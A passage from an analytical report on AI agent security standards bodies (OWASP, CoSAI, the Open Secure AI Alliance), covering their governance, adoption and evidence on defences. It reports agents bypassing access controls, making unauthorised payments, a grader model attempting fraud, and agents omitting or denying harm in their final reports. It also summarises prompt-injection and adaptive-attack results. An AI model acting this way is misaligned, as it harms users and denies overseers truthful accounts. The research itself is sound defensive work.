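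Progress since then has been closer to his worst case. According to MOSAIC's *Roadmap*, the participants meant to finish a charter by 1 August and have their institutions agree to it, because their commitments were only personal until then. There is no sign that they had adopted one by December. The repository had no releases in June. When OpenSSF announced in November that it had joined, it still described the map of initiatives as a goal.

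The most useful result so far is a taxonomy that the AI Exchange built on OpenCRE, an open source catalogue that links matching passages in different standards. A developer can look up a topic such as access control and follow links to what each standard recommends. The SANS Institute announced the taxonomy in April as a beta. It helps people find differences between standards but doesn't resolve them.

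OpenSSF's announcement also contains a small example of the problem MOSAIC exists to solve. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* page lists alignment with ISO/IEC SC 42, the international committee that writes AI standards, as one of the group's aims. OpenSSF instead wrote "NIST SP 800-53 Control SC-42", which is an entry in an American catalogue of security controls and concerns sensors in devices such as phones. OpenSSF appears to have confused two items with nearly the same name.

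### One standard or several?

One argument for a single standard is that practitioners now get conflicting advice. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute says that students who ask which AI security framework to use get different answers from sources they respect. SANS adds that when ten bodies define "AI risk" in ten ways, the effect "shows up as real incidents". It cites its survey, in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills, but this doesn't show that conflicting guidance caused any of those breaches. Fragmentation seems much more likely to waste defenders' time than to let attackers in.

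Zenity, which sells security for agents, worries more about products that can't work together. In August 2026 it mapped 18 AI security initiatives and found seven working on agent security, six in what it called a broadly Western network and the seventh a Chinese standards committee. It warned that their rules could become fixed before anyone reconciled them, and recommended a lightweight coordinating body with a shared registry. It didn't mention MOSAIC, which had set out four months earlier to be almost exactly that kind of body. Zenity's chief technology officer sits on an OWASP review board, so if the company overlooked MOSAIC, the engineer couldn't be expected to know about it.

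Having several standards also has advantages. An error in a single standard would spread to everyone who followed it, and a company that controlled its drafting could leave out anything that embarrassed the company. CoSAI could criticise MCP's assumptions about trust partly because it didn't own the protocol. Agents are also changing quickly, and a group that needed every other group's agreement before publishing might still be debating outdated designs. Although Zenity is concerned about duplication, it doesn't want the initiatives to merge, and it thinks NIST's slow consensus process already struggles to keep up.

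However, the competing initiatives are less independent than their number suggests. By Zenity's count, Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18, and Anthropic in eight. CoSAI has also brought in OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance. If the same companies help write several guides, agreement between the guides is weaker evidence that the advice is right. But those companies could also fix many of the inconsistencies by asking their employees to compare drafts.

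Whether the initiatives need to agree probably depends on what a document is for. Two guides to running an accounts agent can differ without much harm, because a company can read both and take the better advice from each. Differing definitions do more harm, because nobody can add up incidents that companies have recorded under different meanings of the same word. The case for a single standard is strongest for protocols, because two programs that follow different rules may not be able to connect at all. OpenAI and the developers of a community project had separate ways for tools to display interactive pages inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two into one MCP extension, and Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code all adopted it. That feature has little to do with security, but it shows that competitors can agree on one protocol when they all gain from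 it.

Agent identity is the security problem that most needs the same treatment. A bank that receives a payment request has to know which agent sent it, on whose behalf and with what authority, and it can't if every supplier proves identity in a different way. CoSAI published a paper on the subject in April 2026 and later held a working session on a proposed Open Delegation & Identity Standard. The Agentic AI Foundation has its own identity group, and MCP's maintainers keep revising how applications log in. MOSAIC chose agent identity as its first shared topic, and NIST is to convene the discussion. MOSAIC can't make the others wait for the outcome, and each new product that ships with its own method makes a common one harder to adopt.

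## Who can contribute, and who decides?

Anyone can propose changes to the work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, CoSAI or the Open Secure AI Alliance for free, but getting a vote is harder. An engineer could earn one at OWASP through unpaid work, and her firm could buy one at CoSAI. The Alliance doesn't appear to have published how to get one.

### What the rules allow

The CoSAI entries below are based on its steering rules, which it last updated in October 2025. The Alliance's entries are based on its website as of September 2026, and there is no sign that it had published a charter by December.

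| | OWASP's initiative | CoSAI | The Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone | Anyone; early drafts require a free mailing list subscription | Anyone |
| Comment | Anyone, on Slack, on GitHub or in weekly meetings | Anyone, on GitHub or in meetings | Anyone, on its requests for comments |
| Submit changes | Anyone, with no contributor agreement | Anyone who signs an agreement, plus their employer if they act for one | Anyone, for the SAFE draft |
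| Approve changes | Initiative leads, core team and directors | Maintainers for drafts; steering committee and board for official releases | Apparently unpublished |
| Govern | Directors, whom the current directors and core team elect | One board member per sponsor, plus one from the steering committee | Apparently unpublished |
| Cost of a vote | No fee, but a record of unpaid work | $1,300 to $70,000 a year for a board vote; a few free steering seats, which the board awards | Apparently unpublished |
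| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 for documents, permissive licences for code | CC BY 4.0 for documents, Apache 2.0 for code | Members choose their own for tools; none stated on the website for drafts |
| Public minutes | A promise to publish major decisions, but no rule requiring minutes | Steering committee minutes on GitHub; outcomes of board meetings | Apparently unpublished |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None in the project's rules | Limits on votes per company and a ban on sales pitches, but no duty to disclose an interest or abstain | Apparently unpublished |

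The Alliance may be more open than its column suggests. In a typical Linux Foundation project, companies pay for seats on a board that handles money and strategy, while individuals earn seats on a technical committee by contributing. Non-members can always earn a technical seat, though some projects reserve the leadership for members. Under that arrangement, the engineer could help decide how a security tool works but not how to spend the budget.

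Contributors whose proposals are rejected can publish their own versions, but the licences set different terms. Anyone who publishes an adapted OWASP guide must release it under the same licence, so others can copy and improve it. CoSAI requires only credit, so a consultancy could add its own advice to a CoSAI paper and forbid its clients to share the result.

CoSAI's dues also give sponsors influence over its host, OASIS. Sponsors can vote on every candidate OASIS standard, including those from other projects, and in elections for OASIS's board. In September 2025, OASIS's *Board of Directors* included employees of Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which sponsor CoSAI. An outsider who believes that CoSAI shut her out of a meeting therefore has to appeal to an organisation that CoSAI's sponsors help to govern. There is no sign that this has affected an appeal, but it is a reason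 to publish the outcomes of appeals.

At OWASP, anyone who joins the foundation can vote for its Global Board, but that gives them no say in who runs the GenAI Security Project.

Neither project's rules require a security vendor's employee to declare an interest before editing advice to buy the kind of product her employer sells. The host foundations may have general policies that cover this. Even so, listing each contributor's employer and any relevant product beside their name would take very little effort and would let readers judge the advice for themselves.

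### Outsiders who gained authority at CoSAI

CoSAI's steering committee formed in October 2024, and for its first five months only sponsors had seats. In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to invite OWASP to send a representative. According to *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025), OWASP would be the first non-sponsor on the committee. The first outsider was therefore an established foundation with its own AI security projects, rather than an engineer at a small firm.

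The number of non-sponsor seats depends on the number of workstreams. CoSAI has had four workstreams since mid-2025, but its rules are still based on three. Updating the rules would add a seat for another non-sponsor.

An individual has also held authority. When the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) announced its agent workstream, the two leads were Ian Molloy of IBM and Sarah Novotny, an independent consultant. Workstream leads are also supposed to serve as maintainers, so Novotny could accept or reject changes to CoSAI's drafts on agents without representing a sponsor. This is the best evidence that CoSAI will let an outsider do more than comment. Sponsors control the levels above the workstreams, where the four people who chair the board and the steering committee work for Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic.

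### How many people take part?

The available counts measure quite different things.

| What was counted | Count | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts contributing to OWASP's GenAI Security Project | More than 600, from over 18 countries | April 2025 | Press report, no method given |
| Members and sponsors of the same project | More than 20,000 members, 140 sponsors | 2025 or later | Co-chair's speaker biography, no method given |
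| Contributors to OWASP's agent Top 10 | More than 100 | December 2025 | OWASP's own total |
| Contributors to CoSAI's MCP paper | 28 | January 2026 | Names credited in the paper |
| Changes saved in CoSAI's steering committee repository | 326 | 3 June 2026 | GitHub's commit total |
| Copies of CoSAI's agent workstream repository | 40 | 26 July 2026 | GitHub's fork total |
| Copies of CoSAI's Risk Map repository | 35 | 26 July 2026 | GitHub's fork total |
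| Organisations in the Alliance | 122 | Late October 2026 | NVIDIA's list of partners |

IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond top 10* (2025) gives the first figure, and *Scott Clinton*, a conference biography from CyberRisk Alliance, gives the second. If both are roughly right, only a few percent of OWASP's "members" had contributed anything, which would be normal for a volunteer project. Neither figure is specific to the agent initiative.

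Almost a third of the people credited in CoSAI's MCP paper are listed under IBM or Anthropic, and 7% are listed without an employer. These figures are only a rough guide to each company's share of the work, because a credited person may have made one comment or written half the text. Some of the other employers may not be sponsors.

The GitHub figures are harder to interpret. CoSAI keeps minutes, policies and approved papers in its steering committee's repository, so the 326 commits include clerical work. CoSAI tells contributors to fork a repository, or make a personal copy of it, before they propose a change. The agent workstream's repository had 40 forks, so probably at most a few dozen people had prepared changes this way, and many people who fork a repository never propose a change.

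Commit counts also miss work that people do elsewhere. When Beck moved an entry of the agent Top 10 from a Google Doc to GitHub, the commit didn't record who had written each sentence. OWASP's volunteers also work on Slack and across several GitHub accounts, which the project is consolidating. CoSAI's contributors share drafts in Google Drive and argue in meetings, where someone could persuade the group to drop a bad recommendation without making a commit.

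None of the three initiatives appears to have published the share of accepted changes that came from its largest companies or from people outside the sponsors. CoSAI could probably calculate these shares by matching accepted pull requests to contributors' licence agreements. Under OASIS Open's rules, contributors who act for an organisation must name it in their agreement, and OASIS must keep auditable records of the signatures. OWASP doesn't use such agreements, so it would have to ask its volunteers which organisations they work for.

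There is no published measurement of how long decisions take. CoSAI and OWASP publish only target times for their reviews. Document dates give a rougher measure. OWASP took about four months to go from the first public draft of its agent Top 10 to the final list. The Alliance's SAFE draft had been public for four months by December 2026, with no announced decision. The comparison is a little unfair to the Alliance because SAFE, unlike a list of risks, would impose duties on companies.

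### What happens when a company gives a project away

Research on open source software gives some idea of how companies might influence agent security initiatives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software*, collected 92 papers on why companies take part, how they contribute and how they affect development. Researchers could apply the established methods for studying corporate influence to agent security.

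*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on several studies to explain why companies donate projects to foundations. A foundation makes it harder for one company to dominate, and this attracts new contributors, especially volunteers who dislike working for a company for free. However, other studies it cites found that companies still dominated some projects after a foundation took them over.

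The closest precedent for the Alliance is PyTorch, software for building AI models that Meta handed to the Linux Foundation. Yue and Nagle (2024), whose study the paper summarises, found no net increase in contributions after the handover. Meta contributed significantly less. Chip makers and other companies whose products work alongside PyTorch contributed more, probably because they no longer had to worry that Meta would change the software to their disadvantage. Contributions from users, such as app developers and cloud providers, didn't change.

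If the Alliance followed the same pattern, NVIDIA would contribute less, companies that need their products to work with the Alliance's tools would contribute more, and firms that only use agents would contribute about as much as before. One project is weak evidence for a forecast, and Meta might have cut its work on PyTorch anyway. Still, PyTorch's example is a good reason not to count the move to a foundation as a gain for outsiders until somebody has checked who contributes.

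These studies concern software, while OWASP and CoSAI mostly publish advice. Corporate influence may be harder to spot in a written standard than in code. Software that favours one company's chips will run badly on another's, and the other company will notice, but a guide can recommend an unnecessary product and still look sensible.

### The case for letting sponsors decide

CoSAI says that dues fund its technical administration, legal management of contributions, collaboration tools, events and other services. At the listed price of $70,000 a year each, its ten premier sponsors in February 2026 would together pay $700,000 a year. A company that spends $70,000 and the time of several engineers will want some assurance that the project will remain useful to it.

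The staff time companies contribute may be worth more than their dues. In *Rules of Engagement*, Guizani, Castro-Guzman and colleagues (2023) interviewed companies about their open source work and found that the companies contributed developers' time, mentoring and promotion. Their motives were their founders' vision, reputation, business advantage and a wish to give back. Interviewees have an incentive to describe their employers favorably, but three of these four motives don't obviously require control of the project.

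A better argument for giving sponsors control is that it makes adoption more likely. The engineer can write an excellent rule about changed bank details, but it won't protect anyone until the companies that make payment agents build it in. They are more likely to do so if their own engineers helped write the rule and their representatives voted for it. Sponsors also know which requirements their products can meet, which matters because a standard that no supplier follows is of little use to a small firm.

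Plenty of companies evidently support OWASP's agent security guidance without getting a vote in return, which weakens the argument that initiatives need to offer votes to raise money. The project gives sponsors publicity but no votes, and it has 140 of them, according to the co-chair's biography. If all of them paid at least $7,500 a year, the lowest price on its list, the project would receive more than $1 million a year. The real figure could be lower, because the 140 may include past sponsors or organisations that contribute something other than cash.

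CoSAI's sponsors may still be paying for something OWASP can't offer, such as a route to formal international standards. That could justify giving them votes on specifications they will have to implement, but it is a weaker reason to let them choose which subjects CoSAI studies.

### What sponsors might keep off the agenda

Sponsors might insert bad advice, but the bigger worry is that they will never take up questions that could cost them money. For example, a rule requiring an agent's supplier to repay money lost to a fake invoice would give suppliers a strong reason to prevent such losses, but it would also cost them money. CoSAI has no workstream on liability.

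CoSAI's charter is a smaller example. Its founders put hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, outside the project's scope, along with other matters of content safety. If the accounts agent invented an account number and paid a stranger, the supplier would go unpaid even with no attacker involved, but CoSAI wouldn't cover that failure. The board can't widen the scope, so sponsors who later wanted a standard on such failures would have to start another project.

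A security project can have an innocent reason to limit its scope, because it would never finish if it took on every fault of language models. OWASP's list already covers some accidents that involve no attacker. Nobody appears to have shown that CoSAI's sponsors blocked a particular rule because of its cost.

Companies sometimes propose rules that would cost companies money, as members of the Alliance did with the SAFE draft and its duty to report break-ins. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had the most to report, aren't members. The burden would have fallen mostly on companies outside the Alliance, which makes such a rule easier for members to propose.

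SAFE's draft seems to account for interests that companies share. The Linux Foundation says it recommends that no single vendor "or industry segment" control the findings. CoSAI's limit of one vote per company guards only against control by a single vendor. To prevent control by a segment, SAFE would need voting rules that stop, for example, all the model developers from outvoting everyone else. Such rules don't appear to exist yet.

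Researchers could test for agenda control at CoSAI by comparing accepted and rejected proposals and estimating how much each would have cost the sponsors. The records should still exist, because OASIS forbids deleting pull requests from a project's repository. The test would be harder at OWASP, where much of the discussion takes place on Slack and a private list handles sensitive matters. In both places, it would miss proposals that people never wrote because they expected them to be rejected.

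### Who is missing?

Large companies that use agents are fairly well represented. PayPal sponsors CoSAI, and Capital One, DoorDash, Siemens and Visa belong to the Alliance. Virtualization & Cloud Review reports that the SAFE draft also invites "enterprise customers". Such companies know what it is like to depend on a supplier's agent, but a bank with its own security department has different problems from a firm where one person looks after all the computers.

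Small firms can join all of these initiatives but will often be unable to spare the time. CoSAI's dues for a company with 40 employees come to about $158 per employee, roughly ten times the per-employee rate for a company with 2,000. The hours are probably a bigger obstacle. Even one hour-long meeting a week would take an engineer about 50 hours a year, not counting drafting, and her firm might have nobody to cover for her. OWASP charges nothing for a vote but asks for more unpaid time.

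The initiatives could lower this barrier without changing who votes. They could pay a few small firms for their time, or ask them to comment on one page instead of joining a workstream. CoSAI already lets steering committee members in awkward time zones watch recordings and comment later without losing their vote.

The invitations to contribute hardly mention civil society groups. The Open Secure AI Alliance describes itself as open to "industry, researchers, and government partners". The SAFE draft's list of member categories includes independent researchers and standards organisations but no consumer groups, unions or privacy charities. CoSAI's cheapest rate covers non-profit trade associations, which represent companies, but not consumer charities, which might have to pay the same as businesses of their size.

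A charity's staff can comment on GitHub, but they might reasonably decide that their time is better spent talking to a regulator who can order companies to change than joining a technical discussion in which they have no vote.

The people an agent harms have even less say. The supplier in the fake invoice case never agreed to deal with an agent, and patients don't choose the software that can access their health insurer's data. SAFE would have members notify affected organisations and, in some cases, customers, but being notified after an incident doesn't give them a say in the rules that might have prevented it. A reserved seat for consumer or patient organisations would help, provided somebody paid for the expertise they would need to participate.

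Chinese developers matter because defenders everywhere run their models. Hugging Face, for example, investigated its break-in with a model from Z.ai, in Beijing. Yet no Chinese company was among CoSAI's ten premier sponsors in February 2026 or the named drafters of SAFE. OASIS's rules let any person or entity of any nationality contribute, so the obstacles are more likely to be political. A Chinese company might hesitate to send details of its failures to a mostly American exchange while the US government considers banning its models, and American members might hesitate to share theirs with it. China also has its own standards committee working on agent security. The two groups could share advice on configuring an open-weight model safely with much less risk than incident reports, and anyone at Z.ai with a GitHub account can already propose such advice.

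## Is there evidence that agents are more secure as a result?

Several of the controls these initiatives recommend work well in tests. But nobody appears to have measured whether publishing the advice has made the agents that companies use more secure.

An initiative can show that it has published something, that others have adopted it, or that agents now cause fewer or less harmful incidents. Only the last shows that agents are more secure. Suppose the engineer's firm downloads OWASP's list of agent risks and cites it in its security policy. OWASP has published the list and gained a user, but the accounts agent can still send money to a stranger's account if nobody changes the payment system.

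Real products have the same gap between planned and implemented security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes attacks on four agents, each of which was vulnerable to at least one. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, was vulnerable to all of them. Its developers had written a formal threat model and some basic policy enforcement, but they hadn't implemented much of the security they had planned.

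### Who has adopted the guidance?

Researchers and writers of other frameworks have adopted OWASP's agent Top 10. At least two public catalogues sort incidents by its categories, and the AgentThreatBench benchmark has 24 test tasks based on it. The mapping from OWASP to the AIUC-1 standard is weaker evidence of adoption, because an auditor would check a company against AIUC-1's requirements, not OWASP's advice.

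The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites the Top 10 and credits OWASP's lists with turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories". But it also calls them "difficult to operationalize" as controls, so a simple count of citations would overstate Cisco's support.

The Top 10's link to government is indirect. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI security, and the guide is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. But the government published the code in January 2025, eleven months before the Top 10 came out. A year later, Sotiropoulos listed an addendum on agents as still in progress. He also says OWASP consulted organisations including NIST, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, JPMorgan and Airbus about the list, but commenting on a draft doesn't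 commit an organisation to following it.

A requirement is much better evidence than a citation if somebody checks that it is met. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a payment agent until the supplier showed that the agent rejects unconfirmed changes to account numbers. The certification in OWASP's adoption challenge might eventually provide such evidence. In January 2026 Sotiropoulos described the challenge as a current focus, but he named no organisation that had completed it.

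### Do OWASP's categories cover real incidents?

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) provide enough data to calculate an answer in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrations from 2022 to early September 2026 and compared each with the Top 10. They judged 36 to be outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI.

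| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all the records fit at least one category? | 451 of 487 | 93% |
| How many of the records within the list's scope fit? | 451 of 451 | 100% |
| How many of those keep a category from the curator's earlier labelling? | 271 of 451 | 60% |
| How many fit more than one category? | 350 of 451 | 78% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because Kumar and colleagues used fixed rules to assign every category for 175 of the records, and some categories are very broad. For instance, "Rogue Agents" can include almost any agent that does harm outside its authorised scope. Still, the result suggests that OWASP's volunteers didn't overlook a major type of publicly known failure.

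The registry can't show whether OWASP's advice would have prevented any of the incidents it contains. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources lack information on whether a control worked. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to measure how well controls work or to rank risks, and they disclose that their employer sells agent security products. However, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's website, suggests using the registry to check whether goal hijacking accounts for most real incidents, though that check would cover only the incidents recorded there.

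OWASP puts goal hijacking at the top of its list, which fits what researchers have demonstrated better than what has publicly gone wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 199 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In 89 of them, researchers had demonstrated an attack on a product, and 76 of those attacks were prompt injections. But of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target or having powers that nobody had limited.

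Among the cases Kumar and colleagues recorded in which a generative AI agent took the harmful action itself, 81 involved real harm, and 34 of those (42%) had no attacker. The equivalent share in Wang and colleagues' data is 86%. The two teams counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues' records go back to 2022 and include deliberate misuse and attack campaigns among real-world events, while Wang and colleagues put ten campaigns from threat reports in a separate group.

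Neither catalogue can show which kind of failure is more common. A company notices when its database disappears, but may never discover that an attacker has copied its files, or may not disclose it. Even at 42%, accidents are too common to ignore, and a company that tests its agent only with planted instructions would miss them.

The same evidence may also support OWASP's choice of identity and privilege abuse as the third entry on its list. OWASP named no real case of it when it published the list, but *aiAuthZ* (2026) has since classed seven of 11 documented failures as problems of identity or authorisation. The sample is small, and the paper proposes an authorisation system, so its author has a reason to see the problem that way.

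### Do the recommended controls work?

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 replications, to test whether the reported cause had produced the harm. Nearly every replication had a matched control that left out the hazard. In the Replit case, the agent's tests used the live database in the hazard version and a temporary one in the control. Five current models ran each version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

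The researchers added defences to 62 of the replications. For 25 of those, they also wrote an adaptive version to get around the defence. The table shows the combined results for all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in adaptive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
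| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

This supports the main advice from OWASP and CoSAI to put protection outside the model. It also shows that a check on tools can fail when an attacker rephrases an action. The confirmation result is probably too optimistic for a real office, because the simulated user approved only what the task required and never got tired. GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation, 7 of 27 (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

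One replication tested a measure very close to CoSAI's advice to check that nobody has altered a tool since it was approved. In the test, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recognised approved tools by name, and in none of 16 when it compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call.

But Wang and colleagues took their defences from incident reports and vendors' fixes, so they tested the kinds of control that the initiatives recommend, not the guides themselves. A guide can recommend an effective control that nobody installs.

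Other studies show how much defences vary in their effect on agents' ability to complete tasks. *Kairos* (2026) presents a system that enforces rules at the boundary between an agent and the software it uses. In one set of tests, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than without the defence. Some competing defences also stopped most attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks when using them. On more open-ended work, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with the *Kairos* system and 55.5% without it.

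*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) compares simple controls in four situations. In three of them, agents ran untrusted commands or scripts, or picked more powerful tools than they needed, and the controls eliminated the unsafe behaviour. In the fourth, prompt injection, agents followed planted instructions in 90% of runs, and filtering the content reduced that by only 44%, to about half of runs. The filter also added nearly 54 minutes of running time because the agents kept retrying. A stricter list of permitted tools added 36 seconds, but it cut task success by 10% in the scenario where it was used.

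*APPA* (2026) comes closest to testing OWASP's list directly. It uses AgentThreatBench and a second set of office tasks to test a system that controls where information can go. Without enforcement, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the work, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded with enforcement. After blocking an action, the system also helps the agent find another way to finish the job. Removing one of two parts of this feature reduced completion of the office tasks to 35.0%, and removing the other reduced it to 56.5%. So a guide that tells developers to block an action should also explain what the agent can do instead.

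AgentThreatBench covers memory poisoning, hijacking and data theft, which leaves out much of the Top 10. It doesn't test, for example, whether a manager would trust an agent's false assurance that a payment is safe. Many other studies don't report how a defence or an attack affects the agent's useful work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed 86 papers on threats and found only 19 that reported both the attack success rate and how much useful work the agent did under the same attack.

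### OpenAI's 19 published cases

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June. OpenAI added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. These cases are separate from the 19 events in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says only two of those events involved its model.

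There is no sign that any of the 19 published cases went through a shared reporting channel. SAFE was still a draft, and OpenAI used its own voluntary procedure, which it announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI had come under pressure to disclose more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that earlier that month, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't told the public.

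The leading developers may have exchanged warnings under their private agreement, which outsiders can't see. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a small precedent for confidential sharing, as it includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, alongside 24 from public documents.

Advice that was already public covered most of the failures that Forlini describes.

| What happened | What was missing or failed | Earlier advice |
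|---|---|---|
| An agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | Limits on what the agent could reach | CoSAI, July 2025: give an agent only the access its purpose requires |
| An agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it | Approval before spending | Sotiropoulos, January 2026: require approval for individual actions |
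| OpenAI learned of three June cases in August or September | Prompt detection | Sotiropoulos, January 2026: monitor agents for unexpected tool use |
| A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports | A reliable check on the grader | No close match; CoSAI, January 2026, warned against relying on a model for security checks |

OpenAI was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, so lack of access to the advice is unlikely to have caused these failures. A lab also has a reason to loosen controls during a test, since tight restrictions may hide some of what a model can do. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard.

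Grading is a more genuine gap in the guidance. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that OpenAI's training may have rewarded successful cheating, which would make cheating more likely to recur. OWASP and CoSAI mainly advise companies that build or run agents, and their lists offer little help with grading a model during training.

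OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Both changes match earlier advice, but OpenAI said it made them in response to this and other incidents. In this case, the incidents seem to have influenced its practice more than the guides did.

### What a fair test would compare

The number of incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. People were also using more agents and companies were disclosing more failures, so the rise doesn't show that the guidance failed. Totals also depend heavily on what each catalogue includes. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue has 487 records, while *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries. A fair comparison needs a rate, such as harmful incidents per million agent sessions,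 but public catalogues lack data on the number of sessions.

Even an incident rate could mislead. CoSAI recommends detailed logs, and a company that keeps them may appear less secure than a careless competitor because it discovers incidents that the competitor never notices.

A controlled trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask several teams to build the same accounts agent and choose half at random to receive CoSAI's paper on the Model Context Protocol. The others would get the same amount of time, with ordinary product documentation instead. This would test whether the paper leads teams to adopt its controls, as well as whether the controls work, because a team might read about narrow payment tools and still not build one.

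Independent testers would then give every agent the same work, including ordinary invoices, fake invoices, and accidental hazards such as two suppliers with nearly identical names. Each task with a hazard would need a matched version without it, as in Wang and colleagues' study. Software should check the accounts afterwards to decide whether harm occurred, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The testers should also adapt their attacks to each agent's defences and record how much useful work it finished.

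The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose agents cause harm in 20% of tests without the guide and 10% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 196 independent results in each group (7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1²). Repeated tests of one team's agent aren't independent, so running 196 tests on a single agent from each group wouldn't be enough.

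A trial in real companies would be much harder. If 2% of companies had a serious incident each year and the guidance halved that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group, by the same formula. Counting near misses, which are more common, would allow a smaller trial, provided every company defined them the same way and looked for them equally hard. Companies could also adopt the guidance in random order, so that those still waiting served as the comparison group and every company eventually got it.

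Better incident reports would help in the meantime. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts' views, finds that there is no security reporting standard for AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. The most useful addition for judging the initiatives' advice would be a short statement of which recommended controls the company had in place and whether each one worked.
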